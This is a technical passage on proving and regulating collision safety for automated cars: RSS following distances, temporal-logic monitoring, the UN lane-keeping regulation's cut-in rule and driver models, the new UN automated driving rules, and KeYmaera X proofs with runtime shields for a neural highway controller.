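The second row uses example values quoted in Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). The last row is the limiting case in which both cars brake equally hard. In that row, the follower commits to emergency braking instead of comfortable braking, and this change alone reduces the safe distance from the original 79 m to 19 m.

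### The proper response and the induction

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation is dangerous under RSS, although the follower can still avoid a collision. The follower must then carry out the proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a_{\max}$. After that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The leader must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

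Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower who obeys these rules never hits the leader. The cars start at a safe distance. Before they can touch, the situation has to become dangerous, and at that moment the gap is exactly $d_{\min}$. This gap is large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower waits until the gap is safe. Once the gap is safe, the same argument applies again.

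As in the example of the car and the wall, the proof relies on a condition stronger than "the cars are not touching", namely that the follower's stopping point must stay behind the leader's. For the two cars at 30 m/s, this condition requires a gap of 56 m, and the other 23 m of $d_{\min}$ allow for the response time.

### Other lanes, junctions and pedestrians

Cars in neighbouring lanes can often be closer than $d_{\min}$ lengthwise and still be safe, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The sideways distance is safe if a small margin $\mu$ would remain between the cars after both accelerated sideways towards each other for $\rho$ seconds and then braked sideways. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe.

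What each car must do depends on whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance became unsafe last. If a car closes in on another from behind in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the follower must brake. Suppose instead that two cars are driving at 30 m/s in adjacent lanes, and the one 40 m ahead starts to cut in. The lengthwise distance was already below the safe minimum of 79 m, so the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways. If it continues and the cars collide, it is responsible, even though the other car hit it from behind.

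When two cars approach each other head-on on a narrow road, both must brake. If each is travelling at 10 m/s, they need about 41 m between them under the original assumptions. RSS lets regulators demand harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

At junctions, one route may have priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance if it could still stop before entering the priority route. But a driver with priority must still avoid a crash when possible. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light must brake for it if there is enough room.

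The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different values. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a person standing on a residential street could move half a metre before stopping, so cars must be able to stop outside that radius.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the induction to these cases and conclude that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia".

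### Hidden cars, bad measurements and ice

The proof covers any number of cars by considering them in pairs. A car calculates an acceleration limit for each neighbour and follows the strictest one. This works because the rules never conflict. If they also required a leading car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with traffic ahead and behind might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

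Occlusion is a harder case. Suppose the follower in the first example is 79 m behind a car that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. Stopping takes 135 m at 4 m/s², so the follower would hit the vehicle at about 21 m/s. At 8 m/s² it just manages to stop, and RSS's rule about avoidable accidents requires this harder braking. A follower that had relied on the 19 m distance would crash at 30 m/s even with full braking.

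To rule out such accidents, every driver would have to assume that the car in front may be hiding a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this impractical. Even braking at 10 m/s², a driver travelling at 30 m/s would need a gap of 45 m, and they observe that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. RSS instead lets the follower assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is false, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle without being responsible. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible.

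There is also a published proof that no collisions occur despite occlusion if everyone follows the RSS rules, but it considers only views blocked by another road user. When a building or fence blocks the view, RSS lets drivers assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, but the proof does not treat this case separately.

The theorem also assumes that the car knows its surroundings. If the follower overestimates the leader's speed by 2 m/s, it accepts a gap of 71 m when it needs 79 m. If it fails to detect a vehicle, it never calculates a distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object. If each system fails in one hour out of 32,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Fog that affects both systems would make joint failures far more common.

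Ice breaks the guarantee only in some situations. If both cars can brake at no more than 3 m/s², the follower needs 25 m behind a leader at the same speed, because the leader also takes longer to stop, so the 79 m gap is more than enough. But if the leader is on dry road and brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower is on ice, the follower needs 119 m, and with a gap of 79 m it hits the leader at 15.5 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car must detect the ice in time.

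### RSS as an STL formula

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the following and sideways rules into signal temporal logic (STL). Let $D$ mean that the gap to the leader has just become unsafe and the situation is now dangerous. Let $S$ mean that the situation is no longer dangerous or the follower has stopped, and let $a$ be the follower's acceleration. In simplified form, the rule for the follower is

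$$\square\Bigl(D \rightarrow \bigl(S\ \mathcal{R}_{[0,\rho)}\ (a \le a_{\max})\bigr)\ \land\ \bigl(S\ \mathcal{R}_{[\rho,\infty)}\ (a \le -b_{\min})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The symbol $\mathcal{R}$, for "release", means that the condition on its right must hold during the time window until the condition on its left becomes true.

This is a safety property, but it restricts only what the follower does. A trace can satisfy it and still contain a collision that someone else is responsible for. A trace can also violate it without a collision, for example if the follower brakes too late but the leader happens to speed up.

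Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the formulas on recordings of real traffic. With a short assumed response time, human drivers did not often violate them. With a longer one, $d_{\min}$ would grow and more of the same driving would count as dangerous. They also warn that a proof about a simplified car does not show that a real car can always brake as the model assumes. Monitoring the real car does show whether it braked that way.

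The formulas also help with falsification. In a simulation where other cars drive at random, a search for collisions mostly finds cases where another car rams the car under test, and these are of little use for evaluating its controller. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) therefore search for runs with a low robustness value for the RSS formula, in which the tested car itself responds badly.

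They compare this with a plain collision formula for a car and two others. As printed, that formula joins all the closeness conditions with "and", so it is violated only if the car is too close to both others at once. Putting "or" between the conditions for one car and those for the other would correct it.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) also uses the RSS distance in its formulas for the critical scenarios in an international standard for testing automated vehicles.

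### Machine-checked proofs and extensions

The original proofs were written by hand. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the lengthwise rules with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the collision avoidance advisories. They proved that the safe distance prevents collisions whether the cars are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that it is the smallest such distance under the stated assumptions, so with any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision.

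They then derived a monitor from the proof and tested it in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the follower accelerated for one time step too long, early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash. The sideways rules remain unproved, because a car can reverse its sideways movement without first stopping, which their proof for the lengthwise direction doesn't allow. The model also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

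Proving each rule correct does not prove that the whole car is safe. Hasuo points out that RSS needs a separate rule for each driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge. It is also hard to prove that a controller with machine-learned parts obeys the rules, although researchers have since done so for a neural-network driver on a simplified motorway. Hasuo therefore recommends runtime assurance, in which the main controller drives until the last RSS condition that still holds is about to fail, and the car then carries out the proper response as an emergency action. This protects the car in the scenarios that the rules cover. In other scenarios, safety depends on the main controller.

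Another weakness is that stopping satisfies most of the rules. A car that stops in a live lane has avoided hitting anything, but it has not reached the hard shoulder. NII and JST's *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) announced an extension by Hasuo's team called Goal-Aware RSS. According to the abstract of Hasuo's *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, its rules guarantee that the car reaches a goal as well as avoiding collisions. The team proves rules for small parts of a manoeuvre and combines them into rules for the whole. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic behind these proofs as a descendant of differential dynamic logic (dL).

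### IEEE 2846

Since $\rho$, $a_{\max}$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ matter so much, somebody has to decide what a car may assume about other people's driving. The engineering association IEEE addressed this in its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Developers must consider these assumptions whatever safety model they use. The standard also describes ways to check that a model takes them into account.

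In RSS, a statement such as "the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" therefore becomes an explicit assumption that others can examine. The standard is not tied to RSS and does not set every value. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* covers ways to find suitable values for a given type of scenario and road. Two manufacturers could therefore consider the same assumptions but choose different values and get very different following distances.

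### Caution, parameters and blame

One objection to RSS is that it can make cars too cautious. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour with gaps of 79 m, compared with about 4,490 with gaps of 19 m. On a busy motorway, other drivers would also keep moving into a 79 m gap, and the automated car would have to fall back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid excessive caution. They reject any reading of the duty of care that forbids a car from affecting others at all, because such a car could hardly ever change lanes. Hasuo agrees that RSS rules should become more permissive, and cites work in which cars may swerve as well as brake, which shortens the required distance.

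Choosing more optimistic parameters makes a car less cautious, but a manufacturer that chooses them also decides when its own cars are to blame. A car following at 20 m is driving responsibly if $b_{\min}$ is set to 8 m/s², but at 4 m/s² the same car is in a dangerous situation and has to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, since these define what every driver may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

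The most fundamental criticism of RSS, reported by Sogokon and colleagues, is that it ensures that the car does not cause accidents, when the aim should be to avoid them altogether. The difference matters most for pedestrians. Suppose a car with a green light approaches a crossing at 14 m/s while a person waits at the kerb. RSS lets the car assume that the person will stay there, so it need not slow down. If the person steps out 15 m ahead and the car keeps its speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s², it hits them at about 8.2 m/s. Under RSS the car is not responsible, although from 10 m/s it would have stopped in just over 11 m, before reaching the person.

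Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can answer that the rule about avoidable accidents still requires the car to brake or swerve once the danger is apparent, and that pedestrians have priority on residential streets. But that rule doesn't require the car to slow down before the person steps out. It also forbids an evasive manoeuvre that breaks the rules towards a third party, such as swerving into another car's path, even if the manoeuvre would cause only a scrape and save a pedestrian's life.

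Hasuo defends the emphasis on responsibility because zero accidents is unrealistic while other drivers break the rules, and because manufacturers need to know where their liability ends. These are good reasons to have a rule about fault, but they do not make fault a measure of safety. The basic following rule, for example, lets the car in front brake at up to $b_{\max}$ for no reason. A car that often brakes hard for shadows could be hit repeatedly by drivers who follow too closely, and under RSS those drivers would usually be responsible. A regulator would therefore have to count all of a car's collisions, including those for which it was not responsible.

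## The collision clause of the UN lane-keeping regulation

International vehicle law already contains a requirement not to cause collisions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed without driver input. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. The present version, in force since January 2023, allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The systems may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must minimise the risk with a manoeuvre such as stopping.

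The central requirement is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another.

A monitor can detect a collision from a trace, but the trace alone does not show whether the collision was preventable, because that depends on what would have happened if the car had reacted differently. The regulation makes "preventable" measurable in two ways. For a few situations, it states conditions under which the system must avoid the collision. It also describes two simulated human drivers, and a collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver would have avoided it.

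### The cut-in rule

The most detailed condition covers a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the cars divided by their relative speed $v_{\text{rel}}$. The TTC counts from the moment when the outside of the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if, at that moment,

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}.$$

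If the automated car travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, the relative speed is 10 m/s and the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s. This corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m.

The formula comes from the car-and-wall calculation, with the other car treated as a moving wall. Suppose the automated car needs 0.35 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.5 m during the response and by another 10²/12, or 8.3 m, before the two speeds are equal, for a total of 11.8 m. At 20 m/s, the threshold rises to 2.02 s and the total to about 40 m.

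For the rule to apply, the other car must also keep its speed after cutting in, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before the tyre reaches the 0.3 m line.

Suppose the other car cuts in 13 m ahead, which is more than the rule requires, and then brakes gently at 2 m/s². If the automated car responds after 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s², it still hits the other car at a relative speed of about 6 m/s. The rule does not cover this collision because the first condition is not met. The RSS formula, with the values from its first example, gives a minimum distance of about 110 m for these two speeds because it allows for hard braking by the car in front.

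The second condition excludes very quick cut-ins. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 1.15 m sideways before its tyre reaches the line. At more than about 1.6 m/s, its movement is visible for less than 0.72 s, so the rule does not apply. A car that starts closer to the marking can be excluded at a lower sideways speed.

The formula also has no term for a wet road. If the automated car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 1.35 s instead of 1.18 s. It can then satisfy the rule only by driving more slowly. A separate clause requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather.

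Below the threshold, the system still has a general duty to avoid a collision if it can do so safely. For example, with a TTC of 1 s and a relative speed of 10 m/s, a car that responds in 0.35 s cannot avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s², but if it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops closing in with about 0.25 m to spare. If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

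The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum for these rules, lists its changes to the regulation in *UN R157* (2022). The four supplements to the 2023 version cover matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and their summaries list no change to the cut-in rule.

The conditions for other situations are simpler. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. It must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left too short a gap. At up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less, if the point of impact would be within 0.2 m of the car's centreline. Above 60 km/h, it need only apply strategies to reduce the potential for a collision.

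### A simulated competent driver

An annex to the regulation describes the two simulated drivers, which it calls performance models. Authorities may use them as guidance for three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead suddenly brakes. Both drivers can only brake, not swerve.

In a cut-in, the first model works as follows:

1. The driver ignores sideways movement until the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, since cars normally wander that much.
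2. The driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. If the TTC is still above 2 s, the driver waits until it falls below that.
4. The braking then increases for 0.6 s until it reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Simulating this driver for many combinations of speeds, gaps and sideways speeds shows which cut-ins are preventable. A cut-in counts as unpreventable if the simulated driver crashes.

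In the earlier example, the two cars travel at 30 and 20 m/s. Suppose the slower one also moves sideways at 1 m/s. After it leaves the 0.375 m zone, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes and by another 9.5 m before the speeds are equal. The collision is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 21 m when the car left the zone. The tyre reaches the 0.3 m line 0.775 s after the car leaves the zone, by which time a 21 m gap has shrunk to 13.2 m.

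The cut-in rule requires the system to avoid the collision from 11.8 m, but this driver needs 13.2 m, or 15.8 m if the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. In both cases, the rule covers some collisions that the driver cannot avoid. If the other car drifts slowly, the driver starts braking before the tyre reaches the line and can avoid some collisions that the rule does not cover. The two tests therefore give different results for which cut-ins are preventable, because the driver's result depends on the sideways speed and the formula does not include it. The annex accounts for part of this difference by stating that an automated system is expected to prevent some collisions that the simulated driver cannot.

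The second model represents a driver who anticipates. It compares the time the other car needs to reach the automated car's path with the time the automated car needs to pass the other car completely. If the other car would reach the path before the automated car has passed, the model checks the gap. It scores the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

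Suppose the slower car is 40 m ahead in the next lane and begins to drift towards the automated car's lane at 0.5 m/s. Each car is 5 m long and 1.8 m wide, so the slower car needs 3.4 s to move in front of the automated car, which needs 5 s to pass it. The second driver starts braking at up to 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.75 s, when the slower car has drifted 0.375 m. The first driver only begins to consider the risk at that point, and brakes 2 s after the drift began. If the slower car then returns to the middle of its lane, the second driver has braked unnecessarily.

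### Comparing the models with real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which a human driver had narrowly avoided a crash. The recordings came from a US study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. For each event, the researchers removed the human's braking, kept the car at constant speed and used a model to determine when to brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

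| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 or fewer |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three of the first model's crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. The model waits for a fixed change of position and then a fixed reaction time, however abrupt the cut-in is, whereas humans appear to react faster when the situation is more urgent. The second model braked more than 2 s before the human in five events, and once braked for a car still two lanes away.

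Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first driver is not competent and careful enough and that the second is probably too careful. The human drivers were not an especially careful group, since two-thirds were under 35, so a careful driver should react earlier than they did. However, the sample is small, leaves out events in which the driver steered away or was distracted, and covers only one of the three situations.

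Both errors affect what the law requires. If an authority used the first model, it would classify those three cut-ins as unpreventable and could excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary drivers had avoided. If it used the second model, it could require the car to avoid crashes that no human could have prevented.

An earlier comparison, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, used drone recordings of everyday motorway driving. According to Olleja and colleagues, the second model often braked in these recorded situations for cars that never crossed the lane marking. Everyday traffic can reveal such needless braking, but it contains few events that show whether a model reacts in time.

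The results may also depend on how a cut-in is described. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the regulation assumes particular sets of parameters for its three situations without further consideration. It compares how the driver models perform on recorded events and on simplified versions of the same events. For example, a real driver might drift slightly, hesitate and then swerve. A simplified version with one constant sideways speed would remove the hesitation that gave a following driver extra time.

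### Compliance by audit and test

The cut-in rule covers every combination of speeds and gaps above the threshold, so it has the same logical form as the properties that engineers prove. Manufacturers show compliance through documents, simulations and tests, and the regulation does not require a proof.

The manufacturer first gives the approval authority a description of the system and an analysis of what could go wrong, including faults, errors in how the system perceives its surroundings, and misuse by the driver. The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and spot-checks selected hazards. It also simulates a fault in at least one unit of the system, but does not test several simultaneous faults.

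In the track tests that follow, the authority varies the time to collision, gap, relative speed and sideways movement of cars cutting in, and includes cars that speed up or slow down afterward. Some tests must be difficult enough that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a crash, and in others a collision must be unavoidable. Another test checks that the car does not brake hard for a harmless object such as a manhole cover.

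Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to create on a track if they show that its results agree with physical tests, but simulation cannot replace the prescribed track and road tests. The standard road test includes at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is designed for it, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Like the air traffic exam, this is too short to reveal rare failures. Fifteen hours without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that collisions happen no more than once every five hours on average.

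The track tests also cover only some cases. A system that avoids a collision in 10 m/s cut-ins with TTCs of 1.2 s and 1.6 s could still fail at 1.4 s, for instance if its camera fails to detect the other car at that distance. A proof about the braking controller could cover every value in between, but only by assuming that the system detects the other car in time. Manufacturers must also monitor their systems after approval and report critical incidents.

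### The new regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the same UN forum voted for rules on automated driving systems in general, including cars without a human driver. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical sets of rules under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. The 1958 treaty, which also covers the lane-keeping regulation, requires countries to recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 treaty, which has no such requirement.

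The version under the 1958 treaty is not yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The treaty has 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. If it passes, it will be UN Regulation No. 185.

It relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring it after it goes on sale.

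Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft does not set a single performance figure. In the session reports quoted in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative says that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. The rules may still contain numbers, but the emphasis has moved away from thresholds like the one for cut-ins.

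One reason to prefer a safety case is that it can address every situation in a city, including those the cut-in formula does not cover, such as a cyclist at a junction or a child behind a parked van. Nobody could write a formula for each of them. But the cut-in rule is easier to check, because anyone with the recorded speeds and positions can tell whether a car broke it. A safety case needs assessors who can recognise a missing hazard or weak evidence.

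The competent human driver also remains undefined. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this standard, using either a reference driver or another behaviour-based approach. A manufacturer could then choose a driver as slow as the first model or as cautious as the second, and assessors would have to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

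Experts have not fully settled whom a car must avoid. The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. According to the UNECE reports, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group of experts agreed to discuss the proposal further. The draft already lists animal behaviours among the situations relevant to driving.

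The lane-keeping regulation will remain in force for now. UNECE's *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt from it lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose either regulation, and the cut-in formula would bind only those that chose the older one. Detailed requirements may return in national law. In UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative describes a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

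## A highway car with a neural controller, proved collision-free

A proof can cover every way a car ahead might brake, provided someone states how hard that car can brake and how quickly the automated car responds. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) give such a proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* for a simulated highway car driven by a neural network. They prove that the car will not collide on a trip of any length if it stays within a certain set of actions. Neither of the two networks they trained always stayed within that set, so the guarantee covers them only when a supervisor corrects them.

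The task came from ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. Its organisers supplied a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and four neural-network drivers, or agents. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), contain five solutions.

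### Two cars in one lane

Prebet and colleagues model a single straight lane with two cars of length $L$. Let $x_e$ and $v_e$ be the position and speed of the controlled car, and $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the other car. When the controlled car is behind, the requirement is

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (x_e + L \le x_o).$$

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed $V$.
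- The other car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ or brake at up to $b_{\max}$, and may change its mind at any moment.
- The controlled car can always brake at $b_{\min}$ or more, but never harder than $b_{\max}$.
- Its controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- At the start, the controlled car has enough room to brake.

The other driver need not care about safety. The controlled car's braking power may also vary during the trip, for example because the brakes heat up, as long as it never drops below $b_{\min}$.

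### One control cycle

The model is a program in differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic behind the proofs about collision advisories:

$$\bigl(\text{other};\ (\text{control}\,\cup\,\text{skip});\ \text{correct};\ \text{move}\bigr)^*$$

The symbol $\cup$ means "either one", and the star means any number of repetitions. Each repetition goes through four steps:

1. The other car picks any acceleration within its limits.
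2. The controlled car's controller picks an acceleration that passes a safety test, or brakes if its first choice fails the test. The program may skip this step if the controller ran less than $T$ seconds ago.
3. If a car has stopped or reached top speed, the program sets its acceleration to zero where necessary, so that it neither reverses nor speeds up further.
4. Both cars move for any length of time, up to the moment when the controller must run again.

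Because the program can skip the controller, the other car can brake, accelerate and brake again before the controlled car reacts.

### An invariant that leaves room to brake

The invariant extends the stopping-distance condition from the car and the wall, and uses the same worst case as the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Let $g = x_o - x_e - L$ be the gap between the cars, and define the margin

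$$m = g + \frac{v_o^2}{2b_{\max}} - \frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\min}}.$$

This is the gap that would remain if both cars now braked to a stop, with the other car braking as hard as it can and the controlled car at only $b_{\min}$.

A positive margin is enough while the controlled car is braking at $b_{\min}$ or more. Otherwise the car will use up some margin before its controller runs again. Let $a$ be its present acceleration and $D$ the distance it would travel at that acceleration before the controller must run. The invariant is then

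$$g \ge 0\quad\land\quad m > \left(1 + \frac{a}{b_{\min}}\right) D.$$

The factor in front of $D$ comes from the rate at which the margin changes, where $a_o$ is the other car's acceleration:

$$\dot m = v_o\left(1 + \frac{a_o}{b_{\max}}\right) - v_e\left(1 + \frac{a}{b_{\min}}\right).$$

The first term is never negative because the other car cannot brake harder than $b_{\max}$, so nothing the other driver is allowed to do can reduce the margin. The controlled car uses up $1 + a/b_{\min}$ metres of margin for every metre it travels, which is one metre at constant speed and zero when it brakes at $b_{\min}$.

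Each step of the cycle preserves the invariant. A new choice by the other driver changes neither $m$ nor $D$. The controller accepts an acceleration only if the inequality holds for the next $T$ seconds. Otherwise it brakes, which requires only $m > 0$. Setting an acceleration to zero at standstill or top speed never makes the inequality harder to satisfy. While the cars move, the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks by exactly as much margin as the controlled car uses up, so $m$ stays above it.

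The gap cannot become negative either. If it shrank to zero while $m$ was positive, $v_o^2/b_{\max}$ would exceed $v_e^2/b_{\min}$. Since $b_{\max}$ is at least $b_{\min}$, the other car would be faster and the gap would be growing.

The invariant holds at the start and each cycle preserves it, so it holds after any number of cycles, whereas many tools for closed loops with neural networks cover only a fixed number of seconds. For a trip of unlimited length, a worst-case analysis makes more sense than an analysis of likely behaviour. As Fulton and Platzer (2018) argue in *Safe AI for CPS*, a disturbance with a probability of only 5% might still happen at some point during a long drive.

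The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the main theorem for a following car in about 15 seconds and a lemma about the cars' motion in another 21 seconds. As in the proof for collision advisories, the limits on speed, braking and response time are symbols, not specific numbers.

### Checking one state

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 m. Let $b_{\min}$ be 4 m/s², $b_{\max}$ 8 m/s² and $T$ one second. The margin is

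$$m = 100 + \frac{900}{16} - \frac{900}{8} = 43.75\ \text{m}.$$

| Action for the next second | Margin it uses up | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0 m | yes |
| Hold speed | 30 m | yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 46.5 m | no |

If the controlled car accelerated anyway and the other car braked as hard as it could, the controlled car would have 2.75 m less room than it needs and would hit the other car at about 4.7 m/s.

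Suppose instead that the controlled car holds its speed while the other car brakes at 8 m/s². After one second the gap is 96 m, the other car has slowed to 22 m/s and the margin is 13.75 m. Holding speed for another second would use up 30 m, more than the margin, so the controlled car must now brake. If both cars brake to a stop, they end up 13.75 m apart.

A second theorem covers the case where the other car is behind. The argument is the same, except that the controlled car avoids a collision by accelerating towards the top speed. Each theorem includes only one other car, so neither covers a car with traffic both ahead and behind, where the two responses would conflict.

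### From the proof to the network

As with the collision advisories, the proof covers any network that uses only permitted actions. The networks that Prebet and colleagues trained give a score to each of three actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate), and the car carries out the one with the highest score. The team proved that a program choosing by such scores, with the same safety test, can do nothing that the original program could not. A technique called ModelPlex then turned the program into a formula that tests each action. For a following car, it amounts to this:

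- Braking is always permitted.
- Holding speed is permitted if $m > v_e T$.
- Accelerating is permitted if $m > (1 + a_{\max}/b_{\min})(v_e T + \tfrac12 a_{\max}T^2)$.

Engineers can check a network against the formula before the car drives, with N³V, the same tool used on the collision avoidance networks. A network that passes can drive without supervision.

They can also apply the formula during the drive. A monitor modeled on VeriPhy checks the network's chosen action and brakes if the formula forbids it. Justified Speculative Control is a shield that takes the highest-scoring action the formula permits. Suppose that in the state above a network scores accelerating at 0.6, holding speed at 0.3 and braking at 0.1. The monitor would brake, while the shield would hold speed, which the proof also covers and the network scored higher than braking.

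The shield can also restrict a network during training. Fulton and Platzer describe a theorem that, under this restriction, neither the learning process nor the driving behaviour it produces ever leads to an unsafe state, provided the equations of motion are accurate. The network can thus learn by trial and error without having to crash. The training software must credit each reward to the action the car actually took. Otherwise, when the network tries to accelerate and the shield makes the car brake, the software would credit the result of braking to accelerating.

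### The networks fail the check

Prebet and colleagues could not apply their proof to the agents supplied with the case study, because those agents' "brake" command does not match the written specification, in which braking slows the car down. The command instead lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The team therefore trained a new network whose commands match the specification.

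This network drove flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic, but N³V found 14,917 regions of inputs in which it selected a forbidden action. Listing them took 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

A separate test used 1,000 random starting states inside the invariant. The car in front made an emergency stop, and the controlled car could brake only at $b_{\min}$. With the network alone, the controlled car crashed in 996 runs. With either the monitor or the shield, it crashed in none, as the theorem predicts.

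The training explains much of this. Cars in highway-env follow a model that was developed to study traffic jams and rarely produces emergency stops. The network also always had full braking power during training, so it was hardly ever trained on the worst case that the proof covers.

For a second attempt, the team gave other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant and used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons. The new network completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without crashing. But N³V found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 in traffic with emergency stops.

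These results are compatible, because a thousand crash-free runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 0.3% for starting states chosen in the same way. The tool searches specifically for crashes, so its counts do not measure how often the network would crash in traffic. The counts also cannot show which network is safer, because the searches covered different conditions.

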